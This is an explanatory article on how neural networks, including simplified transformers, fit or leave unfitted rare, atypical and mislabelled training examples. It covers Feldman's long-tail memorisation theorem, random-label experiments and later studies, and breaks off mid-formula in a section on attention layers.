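# Can gradient descent fit rare and atypical training examples in transformers?

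## What does it mean for a network to fit an example, or to leave it unfitted?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which are set by training on examples. Each example pairs an input with a label, such as a photograph with the word "bird", or the opening of a sentence with the word that comes next. After training, a network usually gives the right label for most of its training examples. Researchers have found cases in which a network keeps getting a minority of them wrong however long it is trained, and other cases in which it eventually reproduces every label, including the incorrect ones. The examples a network keeps getting wrong often involve something uncommon, such as a rare word or a fact that appears once in the training text.

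Training works by gradient descent. A loss function turns each prediction into a number that is small when the prediction is good, and the training loss $L$ is the average of that number over all the examples. At each step the computer finds the direction in which a small change of the weights $W$ raises the loss fastest, the gradient, and moves the weights a short distance the opposite way:

$$W_{\tau+1} = W_\tau - \alpha \nabla L(W_\tau)$$

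Here $\alpha$ is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a small random batch of examples instead. Because $L$ is an average over $n$ examples, each example's gradient has a weight of only $1/n$ in the full gradient.

The usual loss for predicting labels is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the recorded label. The loss is 0 when that probability is 1, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. With two labels, written $+1$ and $-1$, the network can output a single number $f(x)$ whose sign is its prediction, and the loss becomes $\log(1+e^{-y f(x)})$, where $y$ is the recorded label.

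*Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models. A transformer represents each token of its input (a word or a piece of one) as a vector, a list of numbers. An attention layer computes three more vectors from each of these: a query, a key and a value. To update one position, the layer takes the dot product of that position's query with every key, scales the results, and applies a softmax, $e^{z_t}/\sum_s e^{z_s}$, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The output is the average of the values under these attention weights. A feed-forward layer, a small network, then transforms each position separately, and a full model stacks many such pairs of layers. Theorists mostly study simplified versions. *Benign Overfitting in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism* (Sakamoto and Sato, 2024) keeps one attention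 layer and a fixed value read-out, a vector that gives each token a score, so the network's output is the weighted average of the token scores. If every token in an example scores positive, the output is therefore positive whatever the attention weights are. *Finite-Time Analysis of Gradient Descent for Shallow Transformers* (2026) adds a feed-forward layer after the attention.

### Rare, atypical and mislabelled examples

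*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) uses birds to illustrate how a single class mixes many groups, such as different species, in close-up, in foliage or against the sky. If a collection of labelled photographs contains only one kiwi, that photograph is a rare example. It is also a singleton, because no other example in the collection comes from its group. A photograph in which leaves cover all of a sparrow except its tail is atypical, even if sparrows are common in the collection and the label is right, because it lacks the features that identify a bird in most of the pictures (the dominant pattern). A photograph of a bat labelled "bird" is mislabelled, and a dataset with such errors has label noise.

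The categories overlap. A kiwi is rare, and it is also atypical because it has no visible wings. Early in training the loss does not separate the categories either, because the network's prediction disagrees with the label on all three photographs. There is good reason to fit the kiwi and none to fit the bat, but Feldman's theory of why networks memorise starts from the difficulty of telling such cases apart when there is only one photograph of each.

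### Fitting and memorising

A network fits an example when it predicts the example's recorded label, whether or not that label is correct. Fitting the example in loss is stricter, because the loss must approach zero, which requires a probability near 1 for the recorded label. With two labels, a network that gives the recorded label a probability of 0.51 fits the example, but its loss is still 0.67.

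Memorising involves a comparison between two training sets. Feldman defines the amount by which a learning algorithm $A$ memorises example $i$ of a training set $S$ as

$$\text{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr[\text{correct on } i \text{ when trained on } S] - \Pr[\text{correct on } i \text{ when trained on } S \text{ without } i]$$

"Correct" means agreeing with the recorded label, and the probabilities are taken over the random elements of training, such as the starting weights. Feldman treats a label as memorised when the difference exceeds some fixed constant, such as 0.5. If 99 out of 100 networks trained with an ordinary sparrow picture call it a bird, and so do 98 out of 100 trained without it, the score is 0.01, and the network fits the picture without memorising it. For the bat the figures might be 97 and 4, a score of 0.93. The score is also near zero when networks get the example wrong under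 both conditions, so a low score shows that a network has learned the example from the rest of the data only if the first probability is high.

Computing the score exactly for a dataset of 50,000 images would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead estimated it by training 2,000 networks on random 70% subsets of ImageNet (about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes) and comparing, for each image, the runs that included it with the runs that did not. About 32% of the images scored 0.3 or more. In the sample pictures they show, images with scores close to 0 are typical, and those with scores close to 1 are atypical, highly ambiguous or mislabelled. A high score therefore identifies an example that the rest of the data does not predict, but does not show whether its label is right.

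*Memorization in deep learning*, a survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), found that many papers use "memorization" loosely to mean plain fitting. "Exact memorization", one of the measures for language models, amounts to accuracy on the training text.

### Why the average loss does not settle the matter

When a network misclassifies an example with two possible labels, it has given the recorded label a probability of at most one half. The loss on that example is then at least $-\log(1/2) = \log 2$, or about 0.693. The bound holds for any number of labels, because a wrong prediction means that some other label has at least as much probability as the recorded one. (With many labels the converse fails. A label can win with a probability of 0.3, at a loss of 1.2.)

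If a network misclassifies one example in a hundred, each with the minimum loss for an error, $\log 2 \approx 0.693$, those errors add $0.01 \times 0.693$, about 0.007, to the average loss. A training loss of 0.01 could therefore come from a network that gives every correct label a probability of 0.99, or from one that is perfect on 99% of the data and wrong on all of the remaining 1%. The average loss guarantees that the network fits every example only when it is below $\log 2$ divided by the number of examples, which is 0.000014 for 50,000 images.

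The subset loss is the training loss averaged over a chosen group of examples, such as the rare or mislabelled ones. A loss floor is a positive constant that the subset loss provably does not go below, and a proof has to state whether the floor holds forever or only up to some training step. For instance, Sakamoto and Sato's theorem on attention shows that the network gets every mislabelled example wrong at a particular step. The subset loss on those examples is therefore at least $\log 2$ at that step, but the theorem does not cover later steps.

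### Four reasons why a subset loss can stay high

Identical inputs often have conflicting labels in text, though rarely in photographs. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, gives the context "She is excellent at her role as a", which "doctor", "lawyer", "reviewer" or "mother" might follow. Suppose the context occurs 100 times in the training text, 99 times before "doctor" and once before "mother". A network minimizes its average loss on these occurrences by matching the frequencies, giving "doctor" a probability of 0.99 and "mother" 0.01. The average loss is then 0.056, the entropy of the continuations, and no network can go lower, however large it is or however long it trains. The loss on the single "mother" is 4.6, and a network could reduce it only by increasing the loss on the other 99. Lowering the minimum average would require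 different data, such as a longer context that distinguishes the cases.

A network may leave an example unfitted because it is too small. *Next-token prediction capacity* (Madden, Fox and Thrampoulidis, 2024) shows that a transformer needs on the order of $n\omega$ parameters to bring its loss down to the entropy for $n$ distinct contexts with arbitrary next-token frequencies over a vocabulary of $\omega$ tokens. For a one-layer transformer, that order is also enough. Ten thousand contexts and a thousand tokens would need roughly ten million parameters. Real text has regularities that arbitrary frequencies lack, so it may require fewer. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) instead measures the smallest width (the length of the model's internal vectors) at which a trained transformer stores $N$ items perfectly, and finds that it grows only with the logarithm of $N$.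 A shortage of capacity can only be fixed by using a larger network.

Training may also settle on weights that leave the subset unfitted, even though other weights in the same network would fit it. *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) proves this for a small regression problem with noisy targets. When training starts from very small weights, the network's units first align with a few shared directions, and from then on a network of any width behaves like a narrow one. Given enough data (more than roughly $d^3 \log d$ examples for inputs with $d$ coordinates), it ends close to the ordinary least-squares fit and never fits the noise in individual targets. Continuing to train in the same way would not remove the remaining loss, though other starting weights might lead to a different result.

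Finally, progress on the subset may just be very slow, which is the only one of the four causes that more training time alone will fix. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) groups the tokens that a small GPT-2 language model has to predict by frequency, with about a tenth of the data in each group. SGD made little to no progress on the rarest groups, while Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight separately, made progress on all of them. Since the model and the text were the same, neither a shortage of parameters nor conflicting labels can explain SGD's failure. It is harder to say whether SGD would eventually have fit the rare tokens. A flat loss curve can mean that training has stopped for good or that it is very slow, and a finite experiment cannot distinguish the two without help from a proof.

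### The random-label experiment

Researchers once had reason to expect a good learning method to leave odd examples unfitted. Classical statistical learning theory guarantees that performance on training data will carry over to new data only if the class of models has limited capacity, which is roughly a limited ability to fit whatever labels it receives. A method under that constraint has to leave some of the noise unfitted.

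Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image networks on CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, after replacing every label with a random one. They kept the same settings they had used with the true labels. An Inception-type network with 1.6 million weights reached 100% training accuracy on the random labels but 9.78% on new photographs, which is about chance. With the true labels, it also reached 100% in training and scored 85.75% on new photographs. Fitting the random labels took only about 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as fitting the true ones, according to *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a retrospective on the blog LessWrong.

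Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and $2n+d$ weights can reproduce any labels on $n$ distinct inputs with $d$ coordinates. Their proof projects the inputs onto a line along which no two coincide, and gives each input its own unit, which switches on just before that input and stays on for everything to its right. Setting the units' output weights from left to right then fits one input at a time without changing the output on earlier ones. For the CIFAR10 photographs, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, this comes to about 102,000 weights, and the networks in the experiment had more than ten times as many. The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, but in the experiment gradient descent found such weights.

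Partly corrupted datasets matter more here than fully random ones because they contain a dominant pattern with exceptions. Zhang and colleagues varied the share of random labels from none to all. On CIFAR10, the networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level, so they kept fitting the exceptions after they had learned the pattern, while their error on new images rose steadily towards 90%.

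The fit was less complete on ImageNet. Without regularisation (techniques meant to discourage overfitting), a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels, leaving some 61,000 images unfitted. Zhang and colleagues thought that different training settings would probably have closed the gap. If so, the obstacle was the training rather than the network's size. With both dropout and weight decay, the network still fitted 91.18%. On CIFAR10, though, weight decay alone stopped another architecture, AlexNet, from converging on random labels.

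The same network, trained with the same algorithm, generalised well from one set of labels and not at all from the other, so no property of the network or the algorithm alone could explain the difference. A common explanation is that gradient descent tends to find simple parameter settings among the many that fit the data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object that no theorem connects the simplicity of a single model to good performance on new data, though classical results do so for simple classes of models. A perfect fit also determines little about how a network behaves on other inputs. In the experiments of *Memorization in image classification* (2026), networks that had fitted the same random labels still differed substantially on unseen images.

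Zhang and colleagues studied image networks without attention layers, but transformers can store random labels too. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), transformers were trained for up to 5,000 passes through randomly labelled data, and the most that a model stored rose roughly in line with its number of parameters. These maxima are what training achieved on the dataset sizes tested, so each model's true capacity may be higher.

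## Does good generalisation require memorising rare examples?

Zhang and colleagues showed that networks can fit labels with no pattern in them, but did not explain why a network that is good at its task should also fit the odd examples in real data. Later work proved that a perfect fit to noisy data can be harmless, but in the problems it covered, methods that left the noise unfitted did just as well, so it gave no reason to prefer the perfect fit. Feldman supplied a reason in 2019, proving that if many groups are individually rare but together make up a large share of the data, a learner that leaves its rare training examples unfitted will make more errors on new data than one that fits them, and quantifying the difference.

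### A model of rare and common groups

The model has $N$ points, each representing a group, such as kiwis or sparrows in foliage. Each point has one true label. The learner is given the probability of every possible labelling of the $N$ points, but in the case that matters here, there are so many possible labellings that the labels of other points help little in predicting an unseen label. If there are ten classes and all labellings are equally likely, the other labels don't help at all, and a guess at an unseen label is right one time in ten.

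The learner does not know how common each point is either. Each point gets a frequency picked independently from a list of possible frequencies, and the frequencies are then rescaled to add up to 1. The learner receives $n$ labelled examples sampled at those frequencies, and its error is the chance that it mislabels another example sampled the same way.

Suppose a point turns up exactly once among the $n$ examples. A point with frequency $\alpha$ does so with probability $n\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$, so by Bayes' rule each possible frequency gets a weight proportional to $\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$. The expected frequency of a singleton is then

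$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbf{E}\left[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbf{E}\left[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}$$

where the averages run over the frequencies a point can have. If the trained predictor is wrong on a singleton, it will be wrong again whenever that point comes back, and the chance that the next example is that point is $\tau_1$ on average. Each unfitted singleton therefore adds $\tau_1$ to the error:

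$$\text{error}(A) \;\geq\; \text{opt} + \tau_1 \cdot \mathbf{E}\left[\text{number of singletons that } A \text{ leaves unfitted}\right]$$

Here opt is the lowest error any algorithm can reach. It is above zero because some points never appear in the sample, and even the best algorithm has to guess their labels. The full theorem has similar terms for points that appear twice, three times and so on, and it holds for every learning algorithm and every dataset. The best algorithm in this model fits all $n$ examples and guesses the most likely label for every other point, and it doesn't need to know the list of frequencies to do this.

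The proof relies on labels and frequencies being independent in the model. A point's label then gives no information about how common the point is, and the error is a sum over points of the chance of a wrong prediction on each point times that point's expected frequency.

### Why frequencies near $1/n$ decide the cost

A point with frequency $10/n$ appears exactly once with probability about $10e^{-10}$, or 0.0005, so points that common are almost never singletons. A point with frequency $1/n^2$ may well be a singleton if it appears at all, but a mistake on it adds only $1/n^2$ to the error. The numerator of $\tau_1$ contains $\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$, which peaks near $\alpha = 2/n$. Feldman proves that $\tau_1$ is at least $1/(5n)$ times the share of the data from points with frequencies between $1/(3n)$ and $2/n$.

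The argument that good generalisation requires memorisation depends on having groups that turn up about once in a dataset of $n$ examples, and having many rare examples does not guarantee this. If no point has a frequency between $1/(2n^2)$ and a modest multiple of $1/n$ (the multiple grows with $\log n$), singletons can still be a large part of the dataset, but a learner that gets every one of them wrong loses at most $1/n$ in accuracy.

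Zipf's law, under which the $i$-th most common item has a frequency proportional to $1/i$, provides such groups. Feldman works out the case of 50,000 points and 50,000 examples, where $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$, roughly five times the frequency of the rarest point ($0.09/n$). About 17% of the examples, some 8,500, are singletons. A learner that got all of them wrong would lose $0.17 \times 0.47$, or 8 points of accuracy. A learner that guessed among ten classes would get a tenth of them right and lose about 7 points. The optimal error in this setting is about 15%, because 17% of new examples come from points the learner has never seen and nine guesses in ten are wrong. Leaving the singletons unfitted raises the error to about 22%.

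### Useful examples and outliers look the same

Most singletons in such a dataset may not help generalisation, but the learner has to fit them anyway. In one of Feldman's examples, half the data comes from $n/2$ groups with frequency $1/n$ each, and the other half from about $n^2/2$ outlier groups with frequency $1/n^2$ each. A sample of $n$ then contains about $0.18n$ singletons from the $1/n$ groups and about $0.5n$ from the outliers. Fitting an outlier has almost no benefit, because its group will almost certainly never appear again.

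A learner that knew the frequencies could skip the outliers and lose at most $1/n$. A learner that knows only the list of possible frequencies has to fit every example that appeared once, because about a quarter of them are worth fitting and it can't tell from the sample which ones. Feldman calculates that, with two labels, a learner that fits only half of this dataset is more than 13 points worse than the best possible.

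Standard generalisation bounds, which limit a model's capacity or its sensitivity to single examples, would be misleading here. They ignore how the frequencies are distributed, so they must hold even when every singleton is an outlier. A learner that chose how much to memorise by minimising such a bound would fit no singletons.

The argument also assumes that fitting an outlier does not affect predictions on other points. This holds in the theoretical model, but in a real network, changing the weights to fit one photograph can change the output on others, and the theorem does not account for any resulting errors.

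### From fitting to memorising

The theorem is about fitting examples, which requires memorising them only when the rest of the data does not predict their labels. If ten classes are equally likely given the rest of the data, a learner that has not seen an example guesses its label correctly one time in ten, so a learner that fits the example has a memorisation score of 0.9 on it. Averaged over datasets, the mean score equals the gap between training accuracy and test accuracy (up to a difference of one training example). A network with 100% training accuracy and 76% accuracy on new images therefore has an average score of about 0.24, whatever its architecture.

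Any method that caps the score loses accuracy on long-tailed data. This includes differentially private training, which limits how much one example can affect the result. The size of the drop depends on the amount of data. In Feldman's example, which has ten classes, 5,000 groups with Zipf frequencies, and a learner whose score never exceeds 0.5, the cap lowers accuracy by about 3.5 points with 10,000 examples and 1.5 points with 50,000.

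### Mislabelled singletons

The analysis so far assumes that every recorded label is correct. With label noise, the expected error added by leaving a singleton unfitted depends on how far the learner should trust its label. Feldman measures this by a margin. Given the whole dataset, the margin is the probability that the recorded label is right minus the probability that the most likely alternative is right, or zero if that difference is negative. If the margin is at least $\kappa$ for every singleton, each unfitted one adds at least $\kappa\tau_1$ to the expected error.

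Suppose we replace 20% of the labels with random picks from ten classes. A recorded label is then right with probability 0.82, because a random pick is sometimes correct, and each of the other nine labels is right with probability 0.02, so the margin $\kappa$ is 0.8. In the Zipf example, leaving a singleton unfitted now increases the expected error by $0.38/n$ instead of $0.47/n$. The best policy is still to fit every singleton, even though 18% of them have the wrong label, because the learner cannot distinguish them from the rest.

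The argument for memorising rare examples does not justify fitting every example. If a collection contains hundreds of correctly labelled bats and one labelled "bird", the other photographs reveal the mistake, so fitting it is unnecessary and can do harm. The noisy version of the theorem covers only singletons, and the optimal learner may memorise some wrong labels and leave others unfitted. Standard training fits nearly all wrong labels. Feldman's explanation is that benchmark datasets have little noise, most of it on atypical examples, so developers have tuned their methods to memorise aggressively.

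### What changes when no two examples are identical

In the model, each group is a single point that can recur exactly. Photographs do not repeat in this way, so the theorem as stated proves nothing about them. For example, reversing a good classifier's answers on only the exact training photographs would make its training accuracy collapse but leave its accuracy on new photographs unchanged.

Feldman's extension to continuous data needs an extra assumption, which he calls coupling. It concerns singletons, the training examples whose group appears only once in the dataset. The randomness of training gives a distribution over the labels predicted for a singleton, and another over the labels predicted for a random new member of its group. The learner is coupled with strength $\lambda_1$ if these distributions differ by at most $1-\lambda_1$ in total variation distance, the largest gap between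 the probabilities they give to any set of labels. The distributions are identical when $\lambda_1 = 1$ and can differ arbitrarily when $\lambda_1 = 0$. An unfitted singleton now adds $\lambda_1\tau_1$ to the expected error, so a coupling of 0.5 halves the 7-point loss in the Zipf example.

Nearest-neighbour classification, which copies the label of the closest training example, has $\lambda_1 = 1$ if every member of a group is closer to all the other members than to any outsider. For linear classifiers that roughly maximise the margin between classes, Feldman proves a coupling close to 1 when the groups point in nearly unrelated directions. Round clusters with random centres meet this condition once the number of dimensions is on the order of $n^2$, which for 50,000 examples means billions. The condition is sufficient, but coupling may well hold in far fewer dimensions. For deep networks,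 the only argument is an analogy, that they behave somewhat like both kinds of classifier in their last layer. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether a network that fits one example from a group also classifies the next one correctly.

### Tests on images

Feldman and Zhang tested this in 2020 with the retrained ImageNet networks that gave them their memorisation scores, and with 4,000 more for each of two smaller datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes). If the theory is right, some memorised training examples should each improve accuracy on particular test examples. The influence of training example $i$ on test example $j$ is

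$$\text{infl}(i,j) = \Pr[\text{correct on } j \text{ when trained with } i] - \Pr[\text{correct on } j \text{ when trained without } i]$$

They looked for pairs of a training image and a test image from the same class, where the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image. They found 35 such pairs in MNIST, 1,015 in CIFAR-100 and 1,641 in ImageNet. The two images usually look alike, and most of the affected test images depend on only one training image (774 of 888 in CIFAR-100, and 1,298 of 1,462 in ImageNet). This is what we would expect if each memorised image is the only representative of its group. MNIST has few pairs because its digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples.

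They then removed the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, at most 1,015 of 50,000, and retrained. Over 100 runs, test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 test images in those pairs fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall. The removed images therefore mainly helped the model classify test images that resembled them.

The effect on ImageNet is smaller. Removing the more than 400,000 images with a memorisation score of 0.3 or more lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points, only about 0.8 points more than removing the same number at random. Near-duplicates inflate the CIFAR-100 result somewhat, because photographs from the same series ended up in both the training and test sets. Influences above 0.4 almost always come from such cases, but more than 80% of the influences are below 0.4.

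A harder problem is that these experiments remove examples, whereas the theorem is about a learner that has an example and does not fit it. The two are roughly equivalent if a network that fails to fit an image makes the same predictions on the rest of the image's group as it would if trained without the image. That is plausible, but an unfitted image may still shape the features the network learns, and deleting the image removes that effect too.

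Feldman and Zhang also tested where in the network memorising happens. They trained a network on all of CIFAR-100, froze everything except the last layer, and repeated their procedure while retraining only that layer. Only 38 training images then had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The frozen layers had already placed the memorised images close to others of their class, so the last layer had little left to memorise.

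Researchers still use the scores. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) uses the CIFAR-100 values as the reference for testing a new measure. But it is disputed whether the scores measure memorisation. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) measures how accurately a network predicts random labels attached to its training images, and finds no correlation between that accuracy and the Feldman scores on CIFAR-100. It concludes that less memorisation and better generalisation are not directly coupled, and that the Feldman score measures generalisation. The second conclusion has some merit, since a score is high only when networks trained without the image get it wrong. But the long-tail theorem needs exactly that quantity. The theorem is about true labels that the other examples do not predict, and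 a network's ability to predict random labels could rise or fall without affecting it.

Feldman had already responded to an earlier version of this objection. Arpit and colleagues reported in 2017 that some forms of regularisation make a network worse at fitting random labels without much harm to its accuracy on real ones, and inferred that learning does not need memorisation. Feldman points out that nearly all of their regularised networks still fitted the real training labels almost perfectly while scoring at most 78% on test data, so they were memorising a good deal. Only two of the techniques kept training accuracy lower, at around 97%, and both reduced test accuracy along with the ability to fit random labels.

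### Tests on text

In *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, Zheng and Jiang (2022) repeated the removal test on language. They used DistilBERT, a pre-trained six-layer transformer, on three tasks: judging whether a film review is positive (SST-2), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI), and sorting questions by topic (Yahoo! Answers). The training sets had between 6,920 and 10,000 examples. To save computation, they trained only the last two layers and the output layer, and used an influence function instead of retraining thousands of models. This formula uses the slope and curvature of the loss at the trained weights to estimate how much the probability of an example's label would fall if that example counted slightly less in training. Its derivation assumes a strongly convex loss, which a transformer does not have. As a check, they ran the same method on CIFAR-10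 photographs and saw the pattern that Feldman and Zhang had reported.

SST-2 has sentiment labels for individual phrases, so Zheng and Jiang could measure how atypical a review is, whereas the image study relied on looking at pictures. On average, 23% of the phrases in negative reviews were positive. The figure was 36% in the tenth of negative reviews with the highest memorisation scores and 15% in the tenth with the lowest. In positive reviews, 74% of the phrases were positive in the most memorised tenth and 95% in the least memorised tenth. One of the most memorised reviews is negative but opens by praising the film's "tremendous promise". In SNLI, one of the most memorised cases required recognising that a keyboard is a piano, a pair of words that occurs twice in the training data.

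On all three tasks, removing the most memorised examples reduced test accuracy more than removing the same number at random. On SST-2, removing the top 30% lowered accuracy by 1.44 points, against 0.70 for a random 30%. That 0.74-point gap is about 13 of the 1,821 test reviews. The direction agrees with the theory, but the effect is small. One possible reason is that DistilBERT had already learned most of what it needed about English during pretraining, which would leave few labels it could learn only by memorising them.

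### Rare features in new combinations

In Feldman's account, memorising a rare example helps the model with other members of the same group. It may help more widely if the model can break the example into parts and reuse them. Zhou, Ma and Ge prove that this happens in a linear model (*Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, 2025; published at ICLR 2026).

Each input is a list of $d$ features, most of them zero. Feature $i$ is present (as $+1$ or $-1$) with probability $p_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$. An example contains about $s$ features, mostly common ones. The correct output is a weighted sum of the features. There are many more features than examples, and gradient descent from zero weights ends at the smallest weights that minimise the squared error. Without label noise, those weights fit every training example.

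The proof relies on most examples containing at most one rare feature. Examples with only common features are numerous enough to determine the common weights exactly. Suppose two common features have weights 2 and 3, and the only example with a certain rare feature also contains those two and has the label 9. A model that fits this example must give the rare feature a weight of 4. If the only example with a second rare feature similarly fixes its weight at 7, the model will output 11 for an input containing just the two rare features, even though they never occurred together in training.

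The theorem covers almost all the features that occur in the training data. For a test input that must contain any chosen set of them, the expected squared error is at most on the order of

$$s\left(\frac{\ln^2 d}{ns}\right)^{1-1/\alpha}$$

for any $\alpha$ above 1, which is the same bound as for ordinary test inputs, and it shrinks as $n$ grows. A model that left the singletons unfitted would have the wrong weight for each rare feature and carry the error into every combination.

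With label noise, the training loss may stay above zero even though the model has many more weights than examples, because many examples share a small set of common features and no choice of weights can match all their noisy labels. Zhou and colleagues show that an example with a rare feature found in no other example still ends with zero loss, since the weight on that feature can adjust to fit any remaining error, including noise. The remaining loss therefore falls on the common examples. Each rare weight is off by roughly the noise in its one label, so a test input with $t$ such features has a squared error of about $t$ times the noise variance, up to a logarithmic factor. The guarantee also needs a steeper fall in frequencies ($\alpha$ above 2). It describes where gradient descent ends up, but does not bound how long gradient descent takes to fit a feature that appears in one example out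 of $n$.

The evidence for neural networks is experimental. Zhou and colleagues trained image networks to add three handwritten digits. Small digits were common in training and large ones were rare, with about 77,000 zeros, 955 eights, and between 100 and 550 nines, depending on the run. Every test sum contained a nine in handwriting the network had not seen, and most of the combinations had never occurred in training. Networks that processed each digit separately and then combined the results did well, and their error fell as the number of nines in training rose. A network that received the three images stacked like the colour channels of one picture did much worse.

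A second experiment used ten characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten alphabets, as singletons in the strict sense. Each character was assigned a value from 0 to 9, and its image appeared exactly once in the training data. Each test sum contained two of those ten images and an ordinary digit. Each network was trained with and without strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights that discourages memorising. The figures are squared errors on the test sums.

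| How the network combines the digits | No weight decay | Strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up one number per digit | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Linear layer on the digits' features | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Two-layer network on the digits' features | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Mixes the three images from the first layer | 22.97 | 23.65 |

Without weight decay, the network that mixes the images from the start fitted its training data almost perfectly (a loss of 0.002), but it was still off by nearly 5 on a typical test sum. So fitting singletons is not enough for good generalisation. The architecture also has to keep the pieces separate so that they can be reused.

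The weight-decay column is closer to Feldman's theorem than the removal experiments are, because the rare examples stay in the training data and only the pressure against fitting them changes. But it does not isolate the effect of fitting rare examples, because weight decay also affects the common digits. Zhou and colleagues report only the average training loss, which rose to between 0.02 and 0.05. With about 40,000 training sums, the network could be off by nine on all ten sums that contain an Omniglot character and still have an average loss of 0.0245. It probably did fail on many of those sums, but the average loss is not enough to confirm this. The test images were the same ten used in training, so the experiment tests whether a network can use a memorised image in a new sum, not whether it would recognise another drawing of the same character.

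Reusing what was memorised leads to errors when the memorised label is wrong. In the example with weights 2 and 3, a recorded label of 12 instead of 9 would give the rare feature a weight of 7, and every later sum with that feature would be 3 too high. Zhou and colleagues say memorising can hurt when rare features are mislabelled or happen to coincide with other ones.

### Can common examples supply the missing labels?

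The long-tail theorem assumes that the rest of the data does not reveal a rare group's label. If a learner can work out the label from common examples, it can fit the rare one without memorising it, so memorisation is no longer necessary. Networks do transfer what they learn from common cases to rare ones, so this assumption needs examining.

*Long-Tailed Learning Requires Feature Learning* (Laurent, von Brecht and Bresson, 2022) studies this transfer with a task whose vocabulary has 150 words, divided equally among 5 concepts such as dairy and vegetable. Each category contains sentences that follow one of two nine-concept patterns, one familiar and one unfamiliar. In the main experiment, each of the 1,000 categories has five training sentences with its familiar pattern and one with its unfamiliar pattern. The test uses new sentences with unfamiliar patterns. A test sentence may share no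 word in the same position with the one training sentence that follows its pattern. For example, the model may have to match "butter, yogurt, carrot" to "cheese, butter, lettuce".

A small neural network got 99.8% of the test sentences right. It learned from the familiar sentences that butter and cheese are interchangeable, so it could recognise a whole group from a single unfamiliar sentence. Laurent and colleagues also proved that nearest-neighbour classification with any representation of the sentences fixed before the task is known is right at most 1.6% of the time, on average over all possible tasks.

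The network still has to memorise, because each unfamiliar pattern is drawn at random and nothing in the familiar sentences connects it to its category. A network that never saw the one unfamiliar sentence could only guess among the 1,000 categories. The common data supplies the coupling between that sentence and the rest of its group. A nearest-neighbour classifier on fixed features also gets the training sentence right, since every sentence is its own nearest neighbour, but the label carries over to almost no other member of the group. In Feldman's terms, $\lambda_1$ is then close to zero, and fitting the singleton does almost nothing for generalisation. With learned features, the label does carry over, and $\lambda_1$ is close to 1. Good shared features therefore make each memorised label more useful for generalisation, provided the features cannot already predict that label.

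Whether a network can predict a rare example's label from other training examples depends on what the label is. If the task is to tell birds from other animals, a network that has learned beaks and feathers from sparrows may recognise a kiwi without having trained on one, and the kiwi photograph will then have a low memorisation score. If the task is to name the species, the network can't learn the name "kiwi" from sparrows. The digit-sum experiments fall in between. The networks had to memorise ten Omniglot images, but not the 45 pairs those images form, because a network that knows both values in a pair can add them. A dataset can therefore contain many rare combinations of a much smaller number of rare parts, with only the parts needing to be memorised.

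The answer also depends on the learning algorithm. Feldman's results still apply when a simple rule for the labels exists but the algorithm cannot find it, as with labels from a pseudorandom function, which no efficient algorithm can tell from random ones. An algorithm that finds more of the patterns in the data has fewer labels left to memorise. The share of ImageNet images with high memorisation scores is therefore specific to ResNet-50, and a network with better features could reach the same accuracy while memorising fewer images.

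## When does gradient descent on an attention layer leave mislabelled examples unfitted?

Feldman's best learner can leave a wrong label unfitted when the mistake is clear from the other examples. Sakamoto and Sato proved that gradient descent on a single attention layer can also leave wrong labels unfitted, even when the layer could fit every label. Whether it does depends on the number of examples and the strength of the class signal relative to the random noise in the inputs. The proof covers a limited period of training and assumes a frozen read-out. In experiments and theorems where the read-out is also trained, the mislabelled examples usually end up fitted.

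### The inputs and the frozen read-out

Each input consists of $T$ tokens, and each token is a vector with $d$ coordinates. Two fixed vectors at right angles to each other, $\mu_{+1}$ and $\mu_{-1}$, both of length $\|\mu\|$, are the signals of the two classes. An input whose true class is $+1$ contains

- one relevant token, equal to $\mu_{+1}$ plus noise;
- one confusing token, equal to $\rho\mu_{-1}$ plus noise, where $\rho$ is a small number such as 0.1, so that the token carries a faint trace of the wrong class;
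- possibly some other weakly relevant tokens, equal to $\rho\mu_{+1}$ plus noise;
- irrelevant tokens, which are pure noise.

For class $-1$ the two signals swap roles. The noise vector is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of its $d$ coordinates, so its length is about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ and the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is $\|\mu\|/(\sigma\sqrt{d})$. In a medical scan, the relevant token might be a patch showing a tumour, a weakly relevant one a patch showing an enlarged lymph node, and the irrelevant ones patches showing normal tissue.

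Each label then flips with probability $\eta$. The flip changes only the label, so a mislabelled input looks just like a correctly labelled input from its true class.

The network's output is a weighted average of token scores:

$$f(X) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t\,\gamma_t, \qquad s = \text{softmax}(XW^\top p), \qquad \gamma_t = \nu^\top x_t$$

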